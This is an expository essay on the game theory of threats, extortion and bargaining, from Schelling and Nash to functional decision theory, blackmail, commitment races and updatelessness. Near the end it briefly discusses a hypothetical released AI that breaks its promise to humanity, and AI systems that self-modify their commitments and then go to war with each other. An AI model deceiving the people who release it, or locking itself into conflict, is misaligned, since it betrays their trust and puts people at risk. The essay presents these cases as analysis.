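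The figures also depend on what other people learn from the dispute. A gang member who carries out a threat may frighten later targets. If the fear Alice inspired were worth $300 to her, a refusal would cost her only $200, and she would need to succeed one time in six. Other people might instead stop doing business with someone who ruins strangers. If that cost her another $500 whenever she pressed the button, she would need to succeed half the time. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann guesses that such effects are bad for the threatener in most cases, though he is far from sure.

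He also asks what would happen if Alice's button destroyed $1,000 belonging to each of ten people instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. If the ten don't cooperate, she may be able to threaten them one at a time without fear of retaliation, which he suggests may be how ransomware works. Suppose instead that all ten have agreed to retaliate for an attack on any of them. If she demands $100 from one of them, and carrying out the threat would cost her $2,500 once the others had retaliated, she profits on average only if the threat succeeds more than 96 per cent of the time. Threatening all ten together is difficult for a different reason, because each would like the others to pay and has to worry about paying but still being punished if someone else refuses.

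A target can also arrange to have nothing a threatener wants. Baumann imagines that Bob has a doctorate instead of money, and that Alice's button would cancel the degree and erase everything he learned. She could hurt him badly, but he couldn't hand over the doctorate to stop her.

Schelling's advice to targets is similar, and much of it concerns what to do before anyone makes a threat. A police officer with numbered tickets can write down a car's licence number before speaking to the driver, who then has no reason to threaten him. A voter who can't prove how she voted is hard to coerce. A kidnapper can't collect a ransom if he can't reach the victim's family, so Schelling suggests a law that would confine the victim's relatives and friends as soon as a kidnapping occurred, though he admits it may be impractical.

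A target can also protect itself by limiting what is open to negotiation. If two governments meet to discuss tariffs on cheese and cars, one of them might threaten to raise an unrelated tariff out of spite. The threat fails if the other side's delegates are authorized to discuss only cheese and cars. These measures all make a threat less likely to succeed without requiring the target to stand firm after hearing one. A general policy of refusing to give in to threats has the same purpose, but it works only if the threatener believes the target will keep to it.

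### Threats that both sides choose in advance

So far Alice has named a price and Bob has accepted or refused it. People often haggle over a threat instead, and John Nash developed a theory of what they would agree on. His first model, in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed that the outcome of a failed negotiation was already fixed. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases where the two sides can influence that outcome by making threats.

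The later model has two stages. Each side first chooses a threat, which it must carry out if they fail to agree. The two threats determine the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if talks fail. The two sides then bargain over how to avoid that result, and the model assumes that they can enforce any agreement they reach.

Let *d*A and *d*B be what Alice and Bob have at the disagreement point. They have $20,000 between them as long as nobody presses a button. If Alice ends with *x*, Bob ends with $20,000 − *x*. Nash's solution is the division that makes the product of their gains over the disagreement point as large as possible:

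(*x* − *d*A) × ($20,000 − *x* − *d*B).

When money can pass freely between them and each dollar is worth the same to both, this means dividing the gains equally. Alice receives

*x* = ($20,000 + *d*A − *d*B) / 2.

If neither agent can threaten the other, the disagreement point is ($10,000, $10,000). Together they already have the full $20,000, so agreement brings no gains to divide, and no money changes hands.

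If Alice threatens to press her button and Bob has no threat of his own, the disagreement point is ($9,500, $0). Agreeing makes them $10,500 better off in total, and each receives half of that, $5,250, on top of their disagreement payoff. Alice ends with $14,750 and Bob with $5,250, so the threat gains Alice $4,750 even though she never presses the button.

In this formula, Alice's share depends on the difference between *d*A and *d*B, so she gains from a threat only if carrying it out would harm Bob more than it would harm her. If her button destroyed $10,000 of her own money as well as all of Bob's, the disagreement point would be ($0, $0), and they would still settle on $10,000 each. This supports the last part of Baumann's rule of thumb. Schelling claims that a threatener needn't be able to hurt the target more than itself, but he is describing a different kind of bargaining, in which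 the threatener makes a final demand that the target can only accept or reject. In Nash's model, Bob can point out that Alice would also suffer if the talks failed.

By this standard, Bob's threat to press his button is worth making, because pressing it would cost Alice $2,000 and him only $1,000. If both have committed to pressing their buttons when talks fail, the disagreement point is $7,500 for Alice and −$1,000 for Bob, and the settlement becomes $14,250 for Alice and $5,750 for Bob. Bob's threat gains him $500, which does little to offset the effect of Alice's.

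*Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* extends this approach to any number of players by letting every possible group choose a joint threat. Bob's share would then depend partly on which neighbours might side with him and how much harm they could do to Alice together.

### Empty threats and reputations

Nash's model requires players to carry out their threats if they fail to agree. If nothing binds Alice to her threat, Bob can expect her to back down, so he can ignore the disagreement point she has chosen. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, reports that in 1964 the German economist Reinhard Selten credited Schelling with raising important questions about how people commit themselves to threats, questions that cooperative game theory had assumed away.

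In 1978, Selten later turned the problem into a puzzle called the chain-store paradox. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. In each town in turn, one potential rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, it earns 1 and the chain earns 5. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with nothing.

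The chain would like to threaten a price war against anyone who enters. But in the twentieth town it has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market, and the last rival will enter. The nineteenth rival can work out that the twentieth will enter whatever happens, so a price war in the nineteenth town would deter nobody, and the nineteenth rival enters too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 rivals enter and the chain earns 40.

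A chain that ignored this argument could do far better. Suppose it plans to fight any rival in the first 17 towns and to share the market in the last three. If the first 17 rivals believe this, they stay out, and the chain earns 91. Even if ten of them enter and it fights all ten, it earns 41. Selten accepted that the argument from the last town was correct by the standards of game theory, but thought that real people would, with good reason, think differently and often choose to deter.

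In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that the deterrence strategy can be rational if rivals think there is a small chance that the chain's owner enjoys price wars and would always fight. Even an owner who cares only about profit then has a reason to fight early on, because sharing the market once would reveal his motives and invite everyone else in. A price war costs him 2, but he gains 3 from each later rival that it keeps out.

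Even a very small chance that the owner loves fighting can keep rivals out. In the last town, a rival stays out if it thinks a price war is more than 50 per cent likely. With two towns left, a rival stays out if it thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that the owner loves fighting, because an ordinary owner might also fight to hide his motives. With three towns left, the figure is 12.5 per cent, and it halves again with each further town. If rivals initially put the chance at one in a thousand, they stay out of the first 11 towns.

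These models answer Selten's argument only for threateners who face a series of targets, and only if those targets can find out what happened to earlier ones and have some reason to suspect real spite. A gang that collects protection money in one neighbourhood meets all these conditions. If Alice makes a single threat in private to a stranger, she does not meet them all, so she still needs her contract. Reputation can also help targets in these models, since a shopkeeper whom the gang suspects of being too stubborn to pay has a reason to keep up that impression.

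*Reason Divorced from Reality (2006)* criticizes Schelling's work on bargaining more broadly, as typical of an American habit of relying on technical fixes and military strength where political insight and diplomacy are needed. Some of this is a fair warning about the arithmetic above, which leaves out how Bob came to value his money and whether he would rather be ruined than humiliated. Schelling had conceded much of the point in *The Strategy of Conflict*. He wrote that a theory built on rational calculation might be a good approximation of reality or a caricature of it, and that threats often fail to control madmen and small children.

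### Threat advantage and justice

Nash's solution divides the gains from agreement equally, so it can look like a standard of fairness. In 1955 the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used a related theory to recommend how two neighbours should share their evenings. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet, and each can hear the other through the wall. Matthew would rather they both play at once than have silence, while Luke would prefer silence. A breakdown in their talks would therefore hurt Luke more. Braithwaite's calculation gives Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

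John Rawls objected to this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought that "to each according to his threat advantage" could not be a principle of justice, because a person's power to intimidate others is no reason for him to have more. If Matthew played the drums and didn't care whether Luke played at the same time, the theory would let Matthew play whenever he liked. Rawls concluded that a fair division of gains needs a morally acceptable starting point, which a theory of bargaining can't provide. Dividing $10,500 equally between Alice and Bob is fair only if it was fair for her to put his money at risk.

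Someone who holds the strategic view can accept this objection, because Nash's formula may predict that Alice will end with $14,750 without implying that she deserves it. The objection does count against anyone who argues that a settlement must be fair because both sides agreed to it or shared the gains equally.

Ideas of justice can also affect what selfish people do. Myerson describes two people who each decide whether to claim something worth $99. If only one claims it, that person gets it, but if both do, they fight and each loses $1. If by custom the first person owns it, the second expects her to claim it and does better by leaving it alone. If the custom were reversed, the first would leave it alone. They can hurt each other equally, so only their shared expectations determine who gets the $99. Bob's position is weaker, because once Alice has bound herself to punish him, a custom that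 his money is his own protects him only if somebody will penalise her for ignoring it.

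## The case for refusing to reward threats

If Alice knew that Bob never paid, she would have no reason to threaten him, so he would not need help from custom. Some decision theorists conclude that an agent whose choices others can predict should refuse contrived threats, even when the threatener is certain to carry them out.

Many people feel strongly that nobody should pay an extorter. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann suggests this may be because paying encourages other people to extort the payer, whereas agreeing to an ordinary trade encourages them to offer more trades. The decision theorists argue that refusal can be right even if nobody else will ever hear of it, because the threatener has already tried to predict the answer.

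### Blackmail by a good predictor

Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument with a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim, and publishing it would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that publishes it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once she starts the program, she can't stop it herself. She predicts people perfectly and doesn't want to be exposed, so she starts it only if she expects the victim to pay. The victim then gets a letter explaining all this.

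A victim who follows causal decision theory pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer started the program because she predicted this. Before the blackmailer made her prediction, the victim would have paid for a binding commitment to refuse.

Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, refuses without needing such a commitment. She considers what would happen if her decision procedure led her to pay on receiving this letter. The blackmailer would have predicted that and sent the letter, and she would lose $1,000. If the procedure led her to refuse, a blackmailer who predicts perfectly would never have written to her. She refuses because that result is better. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* traces this way of choosing a whole policy at once to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued for it in 1994.

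Fiona reasons in the same way with the letter in her hand, which can happen only if the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay and also, by mistake, a fraction *e* of the people who would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1,000. A policy of refusing costs *e* × $1,000,000 on average, so refusing is better when

*e* × $1,000,000 < $1,000, which means *e* < 0.1%.

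If the error rate is 0.09 per cent, refusing costs $900 on average. Fiona refuses, even though she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that she is about to lose $1,000,000. If the error rate is 0.11 per cent, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so she pays. (The paper prints 0.011 per cent, which must be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

The threshold is the loss from yielding divided by the loss from punishment, which is Ellsberg's critical risk. Ellsberg compared that ratio with the chance that the threatener would punish a refusal. Fiona assumes the punishment is certain and compares the ratio with the chance that someone would threaten a person who refuses. Bob's ratio is 10 per cent, so he should refuse if Alice threatens everyone who would pay but fewer than one in ten of those who wouldn't. Alice might judge character that well, but few real blackmailers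 could mistakenly threaten fewer than one in a thousand of the people who would refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a letter that extracts money without threatening anything. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor who knows the truth tells her he is writing only because exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and she will pay him $1,000, or it has termites and she won't pay. Evidential decision theory recommends whichever act would be the best news. Everyone who gets the letter and pays has a sound house, so followers of the theory pay.

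But paying doesn't remove termites. If *p* is the chance that the house has them, a homeowner who would refuse to pay loses *p* × $1,000,000 on average. One who would pay loses the same amount plus (1 − *p*) × $1,000. Fiona and a causal decision theorist both refuse. The predictor doesn't harm anyone who ignores him, but he can collect $1,000 from any evidential decision theorist whose house has no termites.

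### Yielding some of the time

Flat refusal does harm when a threatener misjudges the target, or when two honest people disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky proposed a softer rule in a work of fiction, and Mikhail Samin extended it to threats in general. Under this rule, the target gives in to an unfair demand at random, with a probability just low enough that the person making it gains slightly less on average than they would from a fair one.

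Take the split of $10 again, in which a rejected offer leaves both people with nothing. The responder considers $5 each to be fair. A proposer who offers her *x* keeps $10 − *x* if she accepts, so she accepts with a probability *p* such that

*p* × ($10 − *x*) < $5, which means *p* < $5 / ($10 − *x*).

An offer of $4 leaves the proposer $6, so she accepts it with probability just under 5/6. An offer of $1 leaves him $9, so she accepts it with probability just under 5/9.

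| Offer | Proposer keeps | Responder accepts with probability just under | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 5/6 (83%) | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 5/7 (71%) | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 5/8 (63%) | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 5/9 (56%) | $0.56 |

The proposer averages just under $5 in every row, so an even split is his best offer. Yudkowsky would have the responder widen the margin slightly as the offers get worse, so that greedier proposers earn less. If she rejected everything below $5, the proposer would have the same reason to be fair, but she would get nothing from any of these offers. She could also accept each offer with a probability equal to her share of the money. An even split would still be the proposer's best offer, but she would reject half of even splits and 60 per cent of $4 offers.

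The rule lets people whose ideas of fairness differ slightly make most of their deals. If Alice honestly believes she should get $6 of the $10 and Bob believes in an even split, they still agree about five times in six. The rule works less well when their ideas are far apart. If each thinks they deserve $8, the responder accepts a demand for $8 only a quarter of the time, to keep the proposer's average gain to no more than $2. They would agree more often if they adjusted their views after each rejection, but someone who adjusts easily gives others a reason to hold out for more.

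Samin applies the rule to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both go straight, each gets −100. If only one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0. A fair solution is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each on average. Suppose one driver instead commits himself to going straight. If the other swerves with probability *q*, the committed driver averages

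5*q* − 100 × (1 − *q*), which is less than 2 when *q* < 102/105, or about 97%.

When one driver has committed to going straight, the other swerves about 97 per cent of the time and averages about −4, compared with −1 if he always swerved and −100 if he never did. He can swerve this often because even a small chance of a crash cancels the committed driver's gain.

Pressing the button would hurt Alice far less than a crash would hurt a driver. As before, she gains from threatening Bob only if he gives in more than a third of the time, so by this rule he should give in slightly less often than that.

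The table compares this policy with always paying and always refusing, assuming that Alice is certain to punish a refusal.

| Bob's policy | Bob's average loss if Alice threatens him | Alice's average gain from threatening him | Better for Bob than always paying if it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $1,000 | $1,000 | – |
| Pay just under 1/3 of the time | $7,000 | Just under $0 | More than 6 in 7 threats |
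| Always refuse | $10,000 | −$500 | More than 9 in 10 threats |

If Alice threatens Bob anyway, the rule saves him $3,000 on average compared with always refusing, but costs him $6,000 more than always paying. It is also a weak deterrent, because Alice loses only pennies on average by threatening him. If she slightly overestimates how often he pays, or enjoys frightening people, she may still threaten him. Bob could instead pay only a quarter of the time, which would make each threat cost her $125 on average but raise his average loss to $7,750.

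The more it would cost Alice to carry out the threat, the less the rule costs Bob. If pressing the button cost her $5,000, he could pay almost five times in six and lose only about $2,500 on average. If pressing it cost her nothing, any chance of payment would make the threat profitable, so he would have to refuse every time.

Bob also has to know Alice's payoffs, and she has to know how likely he is to pay. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs to refuse, and one who knows something about them to pay with a probability low enough to be safe. If Bob knew only that pressing the button would cost Alice between $100 and $500, he could safely pay just under one time in eleven. When Samin proposed the rule, critics also asked for a formal version of logical decision theory from which to derive it, and supporters had none to offer.

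### Boulders and people who imitate them

If a boulder rolls towards Fiona's car, she swerves, because her policy has no effect on how many boulders roll onto roads. She avoids a charging bull for the same reason, since the bull is not trying to predict how drivers behave. She also pays her rent if her landlord would evict her simply to let the flat to someone who pays.

People can exploit a responder who thinks only about the choice in front of her by committing to a demand they can't withdraw. If a proposer has bound himself to keep $9 out of $10, she takes the remaining $1, and he profits from the commitment. Samin proposes that she instead treat this demand like any other and accept it with a probability just under five in nine. The proposer then averages slightly less than $5, so he would have done better to offer an even split. Her answer stays the same if he bound himself before she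 had heard of the game, because she need not let the order of events affect it.

A bargainer can also avoid making concessions by sending an employee who has no power to make them. For example, a company might assign complaints to staff who cannot give refunds. Arguing with them is useless, but the company chose to limit their powers and keeps the money when customers give up. A customer who wants to discourage this tactic should respond to the company's policy rather than to the employee's lack of choice.

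On this view, an agent should give way to a natural hazard but not to one that somebody created to make people give way. The two may be hard to tell apart in practice, and threateners have a strong incentive to make their threats look like natural hazards. A driver who sees what looks like a boulder rolling towards her should probably swerve, because very few such objects are threats in disguise. But if she swerves every time, others can clear the road by making their threats look like boulders.

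A vow to ignore all threats is itself a commitment to act against one's own interests in order to influence others, so it is a threat by the response test. Defenders of refusal usually excuse it because it still leaves the other side a fair share, which means they need some idea of fairness to say which commitments deserve resistance. Their case also depends on the threatener adjusting to the target's policy, but a threatener can commit to ignoring that policy just as a target can commit to ignoring threats.

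### Dividing money as if there were no button

Nash's formula gives Alice $14,750 and Bob $5,250 because it counts the damage she could do to him. A related solution, the CoCo value, has the same problem. According to *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, the CoCo value assumes that each side tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other's. Anyone who finds a better way to hurt the other side can then claim a larger share. Diffractor later proposed an alternative, the ROSE value, to remove the incentive to find such threats.

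In the simplest case, only Alice can act and Bob can only pay her. The ROSE value takes the largest total they could have together, gives Alice what she could get by doing whatever is best for herself, and gives Bob the rest. If she has only the button, her best choice is to not press it and keep $10,000. Together they could have $20,000, so Bob also gets $10,000 and pays her nothing.

Suppose Alice also has a machine that would earn her $200 and spoil $1,000 of Bob's goods. She would run it whether or not Bob had any money to give her, so telling him about it is a warning. Together they have $19,200 if she runs it and $20,000 if she doesn't. She could get $10,200 on her own, so the ROSE value has Bob pay her $200 to leave the machine off, and he keeps $9,800. Even without the button, he would pay $600 under Nash's formula, because her payment there also increases with the harm the machine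 would do to him.

When both sides can act, the calculation takes each thing Alice might do and finds the most that the two of them could then have together. It subtracts the most that Bob could then get by looking after himself. Let *S*A be the largest result, let *S*B be the same figure for Bob, and let *T* be the largest total they could have. Alice's share is

(*T* + *S*A − *S*B) / 2.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a button and there is no machine. If Alice leaves her button alone, they can have $20,000 together and Bob can get $10,000 on his own, a difference of $10,000. If she presses it, they have $9,500 together and Bob has nothing, a difference of $9,500. *S*A is the larger figure, $10,000. If Bob presses his button, they have $17,000 together, of which Alice has $8,000, a difference of $9,000. If he doesn't, the difference is $10,000, so *S*B is also $10,000. Alice's share is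 therefore $10,000. Whatever a button destroys is subtracted from both the joint total and the victim's best result, so the damage never helps the person who presses it.

The ROSE value also changes smoothly as the details of a case change. If Alice gained $1 by pressing her button instead of losing $500, Bob would pay her $1. A simpler rule would be to assume that Alice does what is best for herself, and then split equally whatever the two could gain by agreeing on something better. Under that rule, Bob would pay nothing if pressing cost Alice anything, but about $5,000 if she gained even $1 from it, so she could get the larger payment by developing a slight preference for ruining people.

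Diffractor proved that when one side can only pay, no other division meets five conditions:

- Each side gets at least what it could guarantee for itself.
- The two sides waste nothing.
- Duplicating an option changes nothing.
- Extra options never hurt the side that acts.
- A free way to destroy the other side's payoff changes nothing.

In this one-sided case, however, whoever acts gets almost none of the gains from trade. A baker who has already baked a loaf and would otherwise throw it away could charge a customer only a cent for it. If they bargained before he baked it, and the ingredients cost $1, she would pay $1.01, still leaving him almost no profit.

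When both sides can act, Diffractor was less satisfied with the proof and called the ROSE value resistant to threats but not immune. The obvious extension to larger groups also fails. Suppose a shared house contains a bomb that will explode unless someone puts a dollar in it, and the bomb counts as a player that would rather explode. The extension gives the bomb less than the dollar it needs, so the house blows up. Diffractor then proposed a different extension that guarantees each player at least what it could secure alone.

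### When the blackmail has already happened

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that Fiona's reasoning comes too late. Suppose you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if exposed, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. People who refuse may be less likely to face blackmail, but you are already facing it.

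Schwarz adds two conditions. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even someone who would refuse can end up in this position. You are also certain that nothing similar will happen to you again, so refusing can't protect you later. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

Fiona refuses in this example only if the blackmailer is extremely accurate at predicting who would refuse. If ruin costs $1,000,000 and silence costs $1, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. With any ordinary blackmailer, Fiona pays the dollar. But the objection remains even if the blackmailer is this accurate, because Fiona will still sometimes accept ruin to save a dollar, knowing that the prediction has already failed.

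Her defenders reply that we should compare policies, counting all the occasions on which a policy prevents blackmail. *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* disputes Schwarz's arguments one by one, and a commenter there says a trivial calculation shows that agents who do well refuse blackmail. The result depends on the size of the losses and the blackmailer's accuracy. Suppose that someone who pays loses 1, someone who is exposed loses 9, and the blackmailer predicts correctly with probability *a* and threatens only those she expects to pay. Someone who would pay loses *a* on average, and someone who would refuse loses 9 × (1 − *a*). Refusing is better only if the blackmailer is right more than 90 per cent of the time.

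Some defenders of refusal add that you can't be sure the blackmail is real. If the blackmailer predicts people by simulating them in great detail, you might be the simulation, and your refusal would then protect the real person. This argument might matter if a blackmailer could run an exact copy of your mind, but it has little force against a human who has only guessed that you would pay.

Both sides agree that Fiona faces blackmail less often and that a causal decision theorist does better once blackmailed. Schwarz grants that an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime should take both facts into account. But he argues that the best design depends on the environment, since somebody might reward causal decision theorists and punish people like Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares call such a situation unfair. They claim only that their theory does well when results depend on what an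 agent does, not on how it reaches its decisions.

An agent can also resist blackmail without giving up causal decision theory. Schwarz suggests giving it a strong sense of pride, so that it would rather bring the blackmailer down than submit. Refusing then best satisfies its desires, and a blackmailer who knows this leaves it alone. The drawback is that the agent actually wants revenge and may pursue it when there is nothing to deter.

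The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a temporary version of the same solution. A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open a safe full of gold within five minutes, or he will start shooting the man's children. The police are fifteen minutes away. Even if the man hands over the gold, the robber may kill the family so that they can't describe his car. The man swallows a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational. He asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them, and when the robber tortures him, he begs him to continue. Threats no longer work on him, and he now seems less likely to remember the car's number, so the robber has less reason to kill him.

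Parfit thought it was rational to take the drug but irrational to act as the man did under its influence. Fiona would say that if it is useful to be known for resisting threats, then resisting them is rational too. The man's method has one practical advantage over hers. A robber can see that he has gone mad, while Fiona has to rely on the robber understanding how she makes decisions.

### Refusal without generosity

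Soares argues that some people are mistaken to expect agents like Fiona to be kind just because they can cooperate in situations where causal decision theorists can't. If someone fills one box with $1,000,000 and another with $1,000 without trying to predict Fiona's choice, and lets her take either or both, she takes both. She also cheats a partner who will cooperate whatever she does, if she would gain by it.

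Some people hoped that an AI that wanted only to make paperclips might leave humanity a few stars in return for being created or set free. Soares replies that it would honour such a bargain only if people's decision to release it had depended on whether it would really keep its side. Suppose people can't read the AI's mind well, guess that there is a 50 per cent chance it will hand over half the universe, and release it because they think those are good odds. An AI that intends to cheat gets out just as easily as an honest one and ends up with twice as many paperclips.

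The traveller in the desert pays her driver for the same reason the AI would cheat. He can detect lies, so she gets a ride only if she is willing to pay. If he took everyone who promised him $1,000, she would promise it and keep the money.

Fiona's reasons for refusing threats also would not stop her from making them. If she owned Alice's button and could tell which people pay, she would threaten only them.

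## The case that refusal does not settle the matter

Alice can reason about Bob the way Fiona reasons about blackmailers. If her policy depends on his, he can avoid her threats by being someone who never pays. So she decides, before learning anything about him, to threaten him and punish any refusal. Bob has already decided to refuse all threats, also without knowing anything about her, so he refuses hers and she presses the button.

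Researchers connected with the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how AI systems might come into conflict, agree that refusal deters a threatener who adjusts to the target, but they see no guarantee that capable agents will adjust. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, addresses people who plan to make a fair demand and stick to it whatever the other side's policy, because adjusting to that policy would leave them open to exploitation. DiGiovanni replies that the other side may ignore their policy for the same reason.

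Bob expects Alice to notice that he never pays and leave him alone, while Alice expects Bob to notice that she always punishes refusal and start paying. Each would be right if the other noticed. If neither does, Bob's policy prevents no threats and leaves him $9,000 worse off each time she makes one than if he had paid. Alice's policy can still do well if enough people in Bob's position pay, for whatever reason.

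### Chicken when neither driver looks

In Samin's version of Chicken, a driver gets 5 if she goes straight while the other swerves, 0 if both swerve, −1 if she alone swerves and −100 if they crash. This time, neither driver lets the other's choice affect her own.

Let *s* be the probability, in one driver's opinion, that the other will swerve. Going straight is better for her when

The inequality 5*s* − 100 × (1 − *s*) > 0 × *s* − 1 × (1 − *s*) holds when *s* > 99/104, or about 95.2%.

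Compared with swerving, going straight gains her 5 if the other driver swerves and loses her 99 if he doesn't. Going straight therefore makes sense only if the odds that he will swerve are at least about 20 to 1.

Few drivers should be that confident about a stranger. But a driver who is 98 per cent sure the other will swerve averages 2.9 by going straight, more than the 2 she would get from a fair coin toss. If both drivers are this sure, they both go straight and crash. Crashes can happen even when the drivers judge each other correctly. If each goes straight 5 times in 104, neither can do better by changing, and they will crash about once in 430 games.

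The confidence a driver needs depends on how much she wants to win and how much a crash would hurt her. In the table, a driver still gets 0 if both swerve and −1 if only she swerves.

| Winning is worth | A crash costs | Going straight is better if the chance that the other swerves is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99% |
| 5 | 100 | 95% |
| 50 | 100 | 66% |
| 5 | 10 | 64% |
| 50 | 10 | 15% |

The first row uses the payoffs from *Game of Chicken*, an entry in an online game theory glossary. In the last row, a driver should hold firm even if she thinks the other driver will probably do the same. An agent that cares little about damage, or a lot about the prize, may therefore take risks that look mad to its rival.

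### Best in hindsight and best under uncertainty

DiGiovanni rejects the argument that very intelligent agents would avoid fighting because both sides of any fight would have done better with a settlement. In DiGiovanni's view, what is best in hindsight may not be best given what an agent knows when it chooses. Someone who insures a house that never burns down would have been richer without the insurance, but buying it wasn't a mistake. Similarly, a driver who was 98 per cent sure of winning will regret the crash, but going straight was the better bet given what she believed.

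Uncertainty about the other side can come from private information, as in Fearon's account of war. It can also arise when a side commits before knowing the other's demand, and more openness about military strength won't remove that uncertainty. In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100, and each prefers peace to war if it gets at least $31. Each can therefore insist on $69 and truthfully say that the other would be better off accepting than fighting. If both commit to that demand at the same time, their demands total $138.

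DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and that extreme demands will be unusual because they are riskier than fair ones. But he objects that the usual arguments make peace seem more certain than it is.

### Acting as if you had moved first

In Chicken, both drivers crash if each imagines that the other will see her choice and react to it. Philosophers were arguing about this mistake well before the debate about AI. *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (Gibbard 1992), a reply to Edward McClennen, discusses a rule under which players judge each strategy by how well it would do if the opponent correctly foresaw it. Going straight scores 5, because an opponent who foresees it swerves, and swerving scores −1, because an opponent who foresees it goes straight. Two drivers who follow the rule therefore both go straight and crash.

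Gibbard and McClennen agreed that the rule was foolish. McClennen thought it followed from the standard game-theory assumption that each rational player expects the other to have worked out what he will do. Gibbard disagreed. In his example, he has won prizes of $58 and $67, and can collect them only if he ticks the right total on a multiple-choice test. He is good at arithmetic, so before adding the numbers he can say that if he is going to tick $130, then $130 is the right answer. It would be absurd to tick $130 for that reason, because the total is $125 and he would get nothing if he ticked any other answer.

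A driver can make the same error. She may believe that if she is going to drive straight on, the other driver expects it, because he too knows what a rational person would do. But it doesn't follow that if she were to drive straight on, he would have expected it and swerved, because if swerving is the rational choice, he expects her to swerve.

Fiona's case for refusing blackmail depends on a claim of the kind Gibbard rejects here, that if she were to refuse, the blackmailer would have foreseen it. This is reasonable if the blackmailer has examined how she in particular makes decisions, but much less so if the blackmailer has only a general idea of how people behave, since her refusal would then come as a surprise. Gibbard instead requires that a strategy be a best reply to the other player's best reply. In Chicken, going straight and swerving both meet this requirement, so it doesn't determine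 which one a driver should choose.

### Commitment races

If each side wants the other to adjust, each has a reason to commit early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes what may happen among consequentialists, by which he means agents that look only at expected results and don't care how the situation arose. They are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and can't retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to any credible threat unless they have to worry about their reputation. When two such agents play Chicken, the first driver to throw out her steering wheel wins, because the other will then swerve.

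An agent loses the race to commit if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, because it will then adjust. If neither knows of the other's commitment when making its own, both can irrevocably commit not to yield, even if they do so years apart.

Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think about game theory for a while and then alter themselves to punish bullying severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Because their standards differ, they go to war when they meet years later.

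The two rules can disagree even in simple cases. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 barrels of fuel. One has room for all 100 and the other for only 50, and each values every barrel it can store equally. Nash's solution gives each agent 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives about 67 to the agent with more room and about 33 to the other, so that each gets two-thirds of the most it could use. If the agent with more room insists on 67 and the other insists on 50, their demands total 117 barrels, and each thinks the other is bullying it.

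Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may commit before they know enough to foresee this problem and make better commitments. They would all benefit from thinking longer, but each gains by committing before the others have finished thinking. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who fortunately had no way to make the threat binding. He is unsure how serious the problem is but thinks it could be very serious.

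### What an agent gives up by learning

In bargaining, an agent can be worse off for learning more, whereas ordinarily it could just ignore what it found out. Suppose two drivers are heading toward each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one waits to see what the other does, she will never crash, but anyone who knows this about her can make her swerve by going straight. If she goes straight whatever he does, he can't push her around, but they will crash if he does the same. Merely thinking hard about him may also force her to give way, if it convinces her that he won't swerve. She can't avoid the problem by choosing which facts to ignore, because any facts she looks at before choosing can influence the choice.

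Decision theorists call an agent "updateless" if it follows the plan that looked best from its original beliefs, even after learning something that makes another act look better. This can protect it from manipulation, but its original beliefs may have been poor. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, examine this danger with a version of Chicken in which one driver meets a perfect predictor. She loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she swerves and nothing if the predictor gives way. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that she will go straight whatever it does, but with probability *c* the predictor is "crazy" and always goes straight. She loses 10*c* on average if she always goes straight, and 1 if her policy is to swerve whenever the predictor goes straight, so she should be willing to swerve if *c* is above 10 per cent.

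Now suppose she had never thought of crazy predictors when she chose her policy, and the possibility occurs to her only when she sees the predictor going straight. If she sticks to her original plan, she may crash into a predictor that was never going to swerve. If she asks what she would have planned had she thought of this from the start, she may decide to swerve. A normal predictor can foresee that too, and will go straight to make her consider that it might be crazy.

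Macé and colleagues show that no way of revising plans can always be both immune to this trick and best by the agent's improved beliefs. They prefer an agent that revises its plans, even if it is sometimes exploited. That preference seems right for an agent whose initial beliefs were crude, but it gives rivals a reason to try the trick.

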